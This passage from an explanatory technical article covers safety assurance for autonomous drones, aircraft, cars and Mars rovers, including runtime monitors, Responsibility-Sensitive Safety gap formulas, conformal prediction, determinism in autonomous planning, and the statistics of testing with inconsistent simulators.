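Sarathy and colleagues, two of whom worked for the drone manufacturer Northrop Grumman, recommend the method to regulators but list several unsolved problems, including how to combine uncertainty from several sensors into a single safe limit and what to require of a drone in a situation that nobody anticipated. They also point out that no formal specification distinguishes the pixels of a pedestrian from those of a colour photograph of a person. A monitor can easily check whether a drone is 30 metres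 from a fence at known coordinates, but to check its distance from a person, the monitor must first recognise the person, which may require the same kind of neural network that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses runtime assurance with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. It repeatedly predicts the path an F-16 fighter would follow during a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

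Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor told him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force has since credited the system with more rescues.

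A count of rescues is good evidence that the system can work, but it does not show how often the system fails or pulls up unnecessarily. Unnecessary pull-ups matter because real emergencies are rare. If a pilot would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours and the system pulled up unnecessarily once in 1,000, pilots would experience 100 unnecessary pull-ups for every rescue. During the system's development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

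The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Acting so late leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

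Hobbs and colleagues report that knowing the system was 98% reliable increased test pilots' trust in it. That figure does not separate missed collisions from false alarms, and reducing one often increases the other. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. They can also switch the system off. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting subsystem has failed.

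### Rules for gaps between vehicles

Auto GCAS has an advantage over any system on a road because terrain does not move. A bound that involves other vehicles must include assumptions about what their drivers will do.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

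d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a until then. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than B. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, as in the drone calculation, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

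Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the front car could brake at 9 m/s², the gap would have to be 43.2 metres. A rear car that kept the smaller gap and did no more than the rules required could then hit the front car. If the front car hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost at once, the rear car would need a gap of about 65 metres.

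RSS also has rules for side-to-side gaps, right of way and places where a driver's view is blocked. If everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold, cars do not collide, but a car that follows the rules can still be hit by a driver who does not. The formula does not give the probability that another driver will exceed an assumed limit, so engineers have to estimate it from traffic records.

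IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions developers must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard they might brake or how fast they might go. It does not set the values. A manufacturer that assumed B = 6 instead of 8 would calculate a gap of 32 metres instead of 40.4, so two cars could comply with the standard and keep very different distances.

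### Bounds from past data

Conformal prediction uses past forecasting errors to calculate how large the next one is likely to be. Suppose a car's software predicts where each pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers collect n past predictions that they did not use to train the software, and measure the error in each. To allow a failure probability of ε, they take the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

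when the errors are in order from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. If it is 1.8 metres, the car keeps clear of a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around each predicted position.

If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. This guarantee holds even if the prediction software is inaccurate, although worse software produces larger circles.

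The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. It can fail if engineers collected the data in summer and the car now drives on ice, or if pedestrians step back because the car behaves differently from the cars in the data. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Engineers can instead treat a pedestrian's whole walk as one case and use its largest error, which also makes the guarantee cover the whole walk rather than a single moment.

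Even with suitable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If 10% of pedestrians are children, a method could cover 97% of adults and only 77% of children and still reach 95% overall. Engineers also need at least 999,999 past cases to get a finite circle with a failure probability of one in a million. Some versions of the method widen the circles after a miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near its target when conditions change but does not protect the pedestrians involved in those misses.

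Combining several detectors can reduce the failure probability with less data, but it requires a different assumption. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) describes a vehicle that runs hazard detectors one after another. The vehicle stops if any detector reports a hazard. It continues once the detectors have reported a clear path and their combined chance of error is low enough. If neither happens before a deadline, an emergency handler takes over.

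In one of their examples, two detectors have error probabilities of at most 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is at most 1 in 10 million. But if fog makes them fail together, that chance could reach 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

RSS gives a definite guarantee if drivers stay within assumed limits, while conformal prediction gives a probability for cases that resemble past ones. A car could, for example, apply RSS to the vehicle ahead and conformal prediction to pedestrians, whose movements are harder to bound with a formula.

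### Learned controllers and learned filters

Hobbs and colleagues stress that a runtime assurance guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can replace one neural network with a much larger one without repeating the proof. They can also use the monitor during training, as a "shield" that prevents a network from taking dangerous actions. A poor network will trigger the backup often, so the vehicle may be safe but fail to complete its task.

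Some recent work uses learning in the filter as well. The filter that Wabersich and colleagues designed in 2025 solves a small optimisation problem each time it chooses a command, and they offer a learned approximation for computers too slow to solve it in time. Their formal guarantee covers a learned controller behind the exact filter, provided disturbances stay within a stated limit, but it does not extend to the learned filter. Engineers could recover some protection by checking each of the learned filter's commands against the exact safety condition and braking if a command fails the check.

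### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The drone's 30-metre line depends on its braking at 5 metres per second squared. If a heavy load reduced this to 4, the drone could reach the fence at 6.7 metres per second and stop 5.6 metres beyond it, even if the network behaved normally and the monitor acted on time.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, a barrier function can keep a system inside a relaxed version of the original safe set. If the fence is a hard limit, the designer must shrink the original set so that the relaxed one still fits inside the fence. For a drone that may brake at only 4 m/s², the monitor has to act 35.6 metres from the fence. Allowing for still worse brakes or stronger winds would further shrink the area where the drone can work.

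A sensor fault can make the network and the monitor fail together. If both use the same satellite receiver, and its position error is 10 metres instead of 1.5, the drone can end up 8.5 metres beyond the fence. A separate sensor for the monitor reduces this risk. However, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) cites the counterargument that the main system's sensors will usually be better than the monitor's, so the monitor should use them too. A modest independent sensor is probably enough for a fence, but it may not be enough for detecting a cyclist at night.

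Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but they are more cautious about using it with machine learning. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs also use machine learning. When a system has several monitors and backups, choosing between them can become as hard to verify as the controller they protect. Fenn and colleagues are more optimistic when engineers can specify the choice precisely, because engineers might then be able to formally verify even a neural network that makes it.

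### When the backup causes problems

Some situations have no safe backup. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Two backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the boundary. A system that considers both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids them, but such a system costs more and takes longer to develop.

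A backup may also be much less capable than the controller it replaces. For example, if engineers chose a neural network because it could land in stronger winds than older software, the older software may be a poor backup in those winds. Fenn and colleagues therefore want designers to consider how often the backup will be in control, as well as whether it works.

If the network keeps flying towards the fence and the monitor returns control as soon as the drone is clear, control may switch between them several times a second. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out motors and make a ride unpleasant. Designers can prevent it by making the drone retreat to, say, 40 metres from the fence before the network regains control. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, a Simplex switch went from full acceleration to full braking, while a barrier filter slowed the vehicle more gradually and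 kept it slightly further from the limit.

A drone can stay inside its fence and still confuse people nearby, for example by flying at them at full speed until it reaches the 30-metre line. Designers can reduce this confusion with limits such as a maximum of 5 metres per second within 50 metres of the fence, or a rule that the drone must not reverse a turn while passing another aircraft. The backup manoeuvre should also be easy to recognise. F-16 pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it rolled the wings level and pulled up, as their training had taught them.

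## Whether autonomy must cost determinism

Runtime assurance can keep a vehicle within bounds even when nobody can predict what its main controller will do. Designers might still prefer a predictable controller, but some engineers argue that an autonomous vehicle cannot have one because it has to make choices that nobody specified in advance.

### The case for a trade-off

If the US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operator, it flew to a preplanned point and landed. Costello and Xu note in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that it did not evaluate the landing point when it got there. This made the helicopter predictable, but it would have been dangerous if someone had parked a lorry on the spot. A designer could add rules for lorries, tents and fallen trees, but no list would cover every obstacle. A helicopter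 with the goal "land somewhere safe nearby" could cope with unlisted obstacles, but nobody could look up its landing point before the flight.

Designers need autonomy only where they cannot script the right action for every situation, so an autonomous system must sometimes do things that its designers did not specify. Costello and Xu build this into their definitions, which associate automation with deterministic behaviour and autonomy with nondeterministic behaviour, in which the input conditions do not determine exactly what the system will do.

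British military doctrine makes a similar distinction, but bases it on predictability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017, now archived) defines an automated system as one that follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defines an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The autonomous system's overall activity will be predictable, but "individual actions may not be". A commander might know that an autonomous aircraft will search a valley and return by noon, but not which side it will search first.

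This definition supports a trade-off less strongly than it may seem to. The phrase "may not be" allows individual actions to be unpredictable but does not require them to be, and the definition does not mention determinism. Its standard for autonomy is also strict. The Ministry warns that manufacturers often call systems autonomous that the UK military would consider automated.

### Choosing an action by a fixed rule

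A system can choose an action that nobody listed in advance and still be deterministic. The programmers of a chess computer don't choose its moves in advance. But if it always searches the same number of moves ahead and settles ties by a fixed rule, it will play the same move in the same position.

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes how a machine can work out a plan from a goal. He models its surroundings as a set of states connected by actions. The machine controls some actions, while others can happen at any time. The planner looks for a group of states, W, that meets three conditions:

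- W contains no bad state, such as a collision.
- No action outside the machine's control leads out of W.
- The machine can reach its target from W by choosing the right actions.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a lift through a corridor or a loading bay. A forklift could hit the robot at any moment in the bay, so the bay is not in W. Someone may shut a door in the corridor, but the robot can open it, so the corridor is in W. If there are two such corridors, both are acceptable, and the designer can make the robot deterministic by having it always take the left one.

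When the model has a limited number of states, the planner can calculate every plan that meets the goal. In more complicated surroundings, it can look only a limited distance ahead. It stays deterministic if it stops searching after a fixed number of steps, but if it stops after 50 milliseconds, it may choose a different plan when its processor is busy.

Giving a machine goals instead of a script can make it less predictable to many observers without making it less deterministic. An engineer with a copy of a robot's planner and the same sensor data can predict the robot's choice by running the copy, but someone walking past it in a corridor can't.

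### Sifakis's argument about safety standards

In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues that existing safety standards cannot be used for autonomous systems because of their "stringent predictability requirements". His examples are ISO 26262, for cars, and DO-178B, an aircraft software standard that DO-178C has since replaced.

Under these standards, manufacturers are expected to show, before a product enters service, that it can cope with critical mishaps. For an ordinary automated system, engineers analyse the dangerous situations, decide which ones the machine can handle and leave the rest to a human operator. A fully autonomous car has no operator to handle the rest, and a public road has too many possible hazards to analyse in advance.

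Engineers would also have to turn broad requirements into properties they can check. Sifakis cites a list of 28 skills for self-driving cars, including making "appropriate right-of-way decisions". To verify that skill, engineers would have to define it in terms of distances, speeds, road layouts and events. He considers it practically impossible to do this for the whole list. Learned components add another difficulty, because nobody writes a specification of how a dog looks different from a cat.

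Sifakis would therefore have engineers prove what they can at the design stage and rely on adaptive control for the rest. In his design, a controller monitors the system, chooses the best objective for the current situation, plans how to achieve it and keeps updating its estimates of how the system behaves. He counts a system as correct if it never enters a fatal state and can always recover in time from other faults.

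His argument is persuasive about open roads, but it doesn't concern determinism, because the manufacturer of a perfectly deterministic car still could not list everything the car might meet. His claim that machine learning cannot be verified is too broad. Tools have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which take five flight measurements as inputs, although nobody has a comparable formal description of a pedestrian.

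The proposed remedy resembles runtime assurance, but its controller learns, which could make the system's behaviour harder to predict. Sifakis also acknowledges that choosing an objective and planning for it may take too long in an emergency, when a crude, fast response is often better.

### Letting people set the limits

Neidhoefer and colleagues presented their flight test as evidence that a highly autonomous system can be functionally deterministic. A drone had to fly from 75 feet on one side of a simulated hovering aircraft to 75 feet on the other. The straight path led through the aircraft, so the guidance system had to predict the collision and generate a new path. The drone passed the aircraft by five chosen routes.

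The flight test shows that an autonomous system can be predictable. The drone worked out its own path, yet the researchers knew where it would pass. But they reported only one flight for each route, which is weak evidence of repeatability. The conditions were also easy, because the other aircraft was simulated and the drone did not have to recognise a real one with a camera. A delivery drone above a city would have to detect birds, cables and other drones, perhaps with a neural network, and the test provides no evidence about how predictable it would be.

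Costello and Xu accept that autonomy brings nondeterminism but propose to confine it. They studied how US Navy and Marine Corps helicopter pilots choose where to land when no site has been prepared. Pilots check the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. Under the proposal, an autonomous helicopter could choose any spot that passed these checks. If it reached one of the limits, it would switch to predetermined behaviour, such as abandoning the landing and waiting at a set point.

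Costello and Xu examined the specification with theorem-proving software. Four senior naval officers agreed that the resulting procedure adequately modelled a qualified pilot, provided its assumptions were valid. But Costello and Xu acknowledge that some of those assumptions contain judgements a pilot would normally make. If the helicopter gets the slope wrong, for example, it can follow the procedure perfectly and still land in the wrong place.

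### Five design choices behind "autonomous"

Sifakis argues that autonomy depends on what a system does rather than on techniques such as machine learning. The five functions he lists are interpreting sensor data, maintaining a model of the surroundings, choosing goals, planning and adapting. A robot that plays chess mainly needs to choose goals and plan, while a self-driving car needs all five. We can therefore infer little about whether a machine is deterministic from the fact that it is autonomous. The table shows how five common design choices affect determinism and predictability.

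| Design choice | Ideal determinism | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the machine choose its actions | Kept, if it chooses by a fixed rule | Exact forecasts require a copy of the planner and its inputs |
| Using a frozen neural network | Kept, if the arithmetic is repeatable | Lower for unfamiliar inputs and near decision boundaries |
| Learning in service | Kept only if everything it has learned from counts as an input | Lower, because earlier tests may no longer apply |
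| Working in open surroundings | Not affected | Lower, because nobody knows the future inputs |
| Searching at random | Lost, unless the seed counts as an input | Exact path lost, but limits can still hold |

Learning in service is the hardest case to classify. If two identical robots spend a month learning, one in a hospital and the other in a warehouse, they may then respond differently to the same camera image. An engineer with a complete record of what each robot had learned from could, in principle, reproduce both responses. To anyone without that record, the robots are functionally nondeterministic, because the same situation leads to different behaviour. Engineers could limit the problem by collecting data from both robots, training a new network away from the workplace, and testing it before installing it as a frozen model.

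NASA's Perseverance rover shows how open surroundings can make even a known program's behaviour hard to predict. In 2023, it crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field on Mars. Energy Daily reported that the rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres. Much of the extra distance came from its automatic navigation system steering around rocks that were not visible in the orbital images used for planning. Even with a perfect copy of the navigation software, engineers could not have predicted the path, because they didn't know where those rocks were.

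### When randomness helps

Random choices can be useful when identical machines need to do different things. Suppose two identical robots arrive on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for only one. If they run the same deterministic program on equivalent information, they may both wait, both start forward, and both stop again, indefinitely. Pilots who meet head-on avoid this problem because they are safe if both turn right, but at the doorway one robot has to go while the other waits.

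If each robot chooses "go" or "wait" at random with equal probability, they make compatible choices half the time. The chance that they are still stuck after n attempts is

(1/2)ⁿ,

or about one in a thousand after ten attempts. But serial numbers solve the problem without random choices. The robot with the lower number can go first, much as TCAS uses transponder numbers to settle ties. Randomness is necessary in service only if the robots have no such difference to use, or cannot communicate it.

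Robots also use randomness to search for a path. If an arm has six joints and each can take 100 positions, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations to consider. A popular method called a rapidly exploring random tree avoids checking them all:

1. The planner picks a random combination of joint positions.
2. It finds the nearest combination that it already knows how to reach.
3. It takes a small step from there towards the random one and keeps the step if the arm would not hit anything.
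4. It repeats this until it reaches the goal.

This search does not need new random numbers each time it runs. Engineers can fix the seed, or replace the random combinations with a fixed sequence that covers the range evenly. In a factory where nothing moves except the arm, they can run the search once, check the path and store it. Where other objects move, a fixed seed is not enough to make the arm predictable to people nearby, because moving a box by a centimetre could block an early step and send the arm around the other side.

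An opponent who exploits patterns creates a stronger need for unpredictability. Suppose a robot can guard one of two gates each night. An intruder will do £3,000 of damage at gate A or £1,000 at gate B if the robot is at the other gate, and none if the robot is there. If the robot always guards A, an intruder who knows this will attack B and do £1,000 of damage. If it guards A with probability p, the expected damage is

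3,000(1 − p) at gate A and 1,000p at gate B.

These are equal when p is 0.75, so the expected damage is £750 whichever gate the intruder chooses, which is less than under any timetable the intruder knows.

A patrol robot needs to be unpredictable to intruders, but it can still be deterministic. It can calculate its choices from a seed, which its owner can use to forecast or replay every patrol. The owner must keep the seed secret and avoid repeating the sequence. The robot can also be unpredictable about which gate it guards while always yielding to people in the same way.

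### Scheduling a day on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the Mars rover Perseverance control over its daily schedule in October 2023. Engineers cannot steer the rover from Earth in real time because a radio signal takes about 12 and a half minutes to travel the average distance of 225 million kilometres given in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

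Engineers used to fix the time of each activity before sending the rover its plan for the day. They added spare time and energy in case something took longer than expected, so the rover often sat idle when an activity finished early. With the new system, Simple Planner, engineers still decide what each activity involves, when it may happen and which activities must come first. Software on the rover decides exactly when to start each one, when to heat the equipment, and when the rover should sleep to save energy.

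*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how JPL introduced these capabilities gradually. In an early trial on Mars, the software controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. In the first stage of regular use, it could change the times of activities but not their order. Later it could also reorder some of them and add optional ones if there was enough time and energy.

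Operators can therefore no longer write an exact timetable. The outcome varies because activities fail or take different amounts of time, and because temperatures and available energy differ from the forecast (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The software revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever something departs far enough from the plan.

Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, call this a "non-deterministic system". That is true of a model whose only input is the plan sent from Earth. But none of the causes Chien lists is a random choice by the software, so a model that also included conditions on Mars might allow only one schedule. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), the planning tools on Earth use the same core algorithm as the rover. Engineers can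 therefore forecast a schedule for any conditions they assume.

The rover's operators cannot simulate every combination of outcomes. Ten activities that could each finish early, on time or late would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cases. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the original idea was to simulate many possible outcomes and prevent the bad ones. In practice, operators simulate the most likely outcome and deal with problems if they occur. They rely on time windows, required orderings and other constraints to keep the remaining outcomes acceptable, with the rover's fault protection as a further safeguard. They also choose between major tasks themselves, so the rover will not drill a rock when they planned a drive.

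The software is also easier to predict because it does not search for the best schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators learned to expect activities to start as early as allowed about nine times out of ten, even when waiting would save energy. A more sophisticated scheduler might save more energy but be harder to predict.

By 25 September 2025, Simple Planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, in which 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Waldram describes one case in which the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. These results come from the organisation that built the system, and the 7.7% is not a comparison with the old method. The figure also excludes the recharging days that the rover can skip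 by saving energy, which Chien considers a more valuable benefit.

The new system also caused problems. Of the 159 anomaly reports the mission produced between October 2023 and early 2025, Waldram counted 25 related to Simple Planner. Six involved failed activities, but none of the 25 forced JPL to stop using the system. Engineers also removed some flexibility where the hardware could not tolerate it. For example, switching a heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, so they keep the rover awake through several activities in a row.

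JPL has since used a less predictable tool at the planning stage. In December 2025, its engineers used Claude Code, a programming tool based on a large language model, to plan two rover drives totalling about 400 metres. R&D World reported that they checked each route in a detailed simulation before sending it to Mars. The model might have produced a different route if asked again, but this variation was confined to planning on Earth, where engineers could check the route before the rover moved.

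## Testing systems whose runs differ

A self-driving car may choose a new path several times a second, so nobody can check each choice in advance the way JPL's engineers checked the rover's routes. Its maker has to test it and infer from the results how it will behave in service, which is difficult when the car can pass a test once and fail it the next time.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose a car fails a particular test once in every 20 runs, on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of five passes in a row is

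0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If a fault causes 5% of runs to fail, an engineer who runs the test five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If engineers change the software and the next 20 runs all pass, the change may still have done nothing, because the old software had a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

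In general, a system that fails with probability p per run has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n runs. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 20 runs | 59 |
| Fails less than once in 100 runs | 299 |
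| Fails less than once in 1,000 runs | 2,995 |
| Fails less than once in a million runs | About 3 million |

If one run fails, the maker needs more runs to support the same claim. For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the total rises from 2,995 to about 4,740.

"95% confidence" means that a car with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass 2,995 runs in a row at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the car's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the tests.

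The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. In tests of AUTOSAR's brake assistant, for example, the 100,000 frames after one start-up shared the same timing offsets, so they were far from independent.

### Three billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually count failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ. For catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, aviation authorities use a target of about one per billion flight hours, which they derived from accident records. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take

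3/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a failure, or some 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 342 years, and a significant change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered reliability growth models, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, record how long the next one takes to appear, and extrapolate the trend. Even these models, they found, need far too much testing to demonstrate such low failure rates. They concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, even if its failure rate is that low.

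Companies testing cars face a milder version of the problem. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, describes a method called bootstrapping. A company first drives a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, then uses that record to justify driving further without a safety driver. A single crash weakens the statistical case. The company may then argue that the crash was not the car's fault, or that the next software version fixes the cause. But changing the software also makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

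### Evidence other than test hours

Engineers can avoid some of this testing by examining the design. For example, a proof that the fence monitor always brakes the drone in time covers every command the neural network could give, which no number of flights could do. The proof relies on a model of the drone, however, and someone must still judge how likely that model is to be wrong. Design reviews and strict coding rules also help prevent faults, but there is little evidence linking a given amount of care to a given failure rate.

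Prior knowledge can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Troubitsyna and colleagues report a proposal to treat the claims in a strong safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) as a Bayesian prior. Engineers would start with a probability that each claim is true and update it with data from the road.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and thinks that any fault would cause a failure about once in 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to

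(0.1 × e⁻³)/(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻³) ≈ 0.6%.

A hundred aircraft could fly those hours in about a year. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, the same record reduces the probability that the fault exists from 10% to just 9.7%. For such rare failures, the assessor would be relying almost entirely on their original 90% confidence that the fault was absent.

Road data can test parts of the safety case sooner than the whole. A car may miss a pedestrian in a single camera frame thousands of times for every collision, so engineers can soon discover whether the true miss rate is higher than they claimed. Combining many such rates into one crash rate is harder, because failures may be correlated.

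Fault tolerance depends on several versions of a system failing at different times. If two independently written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the airliner target allows.

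The system can meet the target only if at most one failure in 10,000 is shared. By the 3/p rule, engineers would have to observe 30,000 failures, none of them shared, to support that claim. At one failure per 100,000 hours, this would take three billion hours, which is as long as testing the complete system would take. Butler and Finelli therefore argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Redundancy can still make a system much safer, but engineers cannot calculate its failure rate by simply multiplying those of its parts.

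### What repeating a deterministic test adds

If a car and its test equipment are deterministic, running the same test 59 times gives the same result every time. The repeats confirm that the equipment works consistently, but they count as one trial of the car. The 3/p rule applies to the number of different situations tested, provided engineers choose them at random from those the car will meet in service.

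Determinism saves time because engineers need to run each situation only once and can use the remaining time to test new ones. There are still too many situations to test them all. If a junction has ten features that matter, such as the speed of each vehicle and the height of the sun, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. At one minute each, a single simulator would need about 19,000 years, and the car could still fail at values between those tested.

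Testers often try to save effort by testing the hardest cases and assuming that a car that passes them will pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on eight open autopilots in simulation in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. The car had to cross or merge in front of an approaching vehicle and then stop safely behind another vehicle. A larger gap made the task easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe with a smaller gap would also be safe with a larger one.

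Five of the eight autopilots sometimes passed a case and then failed an easier one. All four single, end-to-end AI systems did this, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenario types. Of the four modular autopilots, only Apollo did, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. One AI autopilot merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point. Waiting was safe, but the extra vehicle should have made no difference.

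They recommend designing autopilots so that passing a hard case implies passing easier ones. A few tests near the limit of what the car can do would then cover a large range of situations. They also recommend that a car that can complete a manoeuvre should be able to complete it when starting from any point along the way, so that one successful test would cover many starting positions. Most of the autopilots they tested lacked these properties.

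### Simulators that give different results

Engineers use simulators because simulated crashes hurt nobody and because a simulator can, in principle, repeat a test exactly. But many driving simulators run on video game engines, which are designed more for smooth graphics than for exact repetition.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differ in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. They gave vehicles and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction, with no autopilot, and ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times. They also varied the load on the computer by running other programs at the same time. The table shows the largest standard deviation in any vehicle's or pedestrian's position at any moment.

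| Scenario | All results | Up to any collision, with the computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, with one vehicle hitting the pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

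Chance and colleagues wanted a spread of no more than 1 centimetre between runs, because a larger error could confuse a collision with a near miss. CARLA met that limit only when they ignored everything after a collision and limited the load on the computer. About five seconds after a vehicle hit the pedestrian, even the vehicle not involved began to vary between runs.

In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. If the true rate is three in 1,000, 74% of 100-run batches would contain no such deviation. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time and looking at the largest deviation, because an average would hide rare large ones. They also recommend fixing the simulator's time step and random seeds.

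Later studies added a driving system and checked whether the test result changed between runs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each randomly generated test ten times in the CARLA or BeamNG simulator. They used 1,000 tests for each setup except TransFuser, which had 100. They fixed the random seeds they could control. The table shows the percentage of tests that still passed in some runs and failed in others.

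| Driving system and simulator | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot, with several neural networks, in CARLA | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| TransFuser, with one neural network, in CARLA | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot, alone on a one-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

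The low rate in the last row suggests that traffic and junctions cause much of the variation. Amini and colleagues attribute Pylot's advantage over TransFuser to a separate conventional controller, which can correct small errors from the networks.

Testers sometimes discard tests with inconsistent results, which could hide real faults. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 inconsistent tests and found only one that showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. In others, a car hit another vehicle in some runs or stayed at a traffic light after it turned green.

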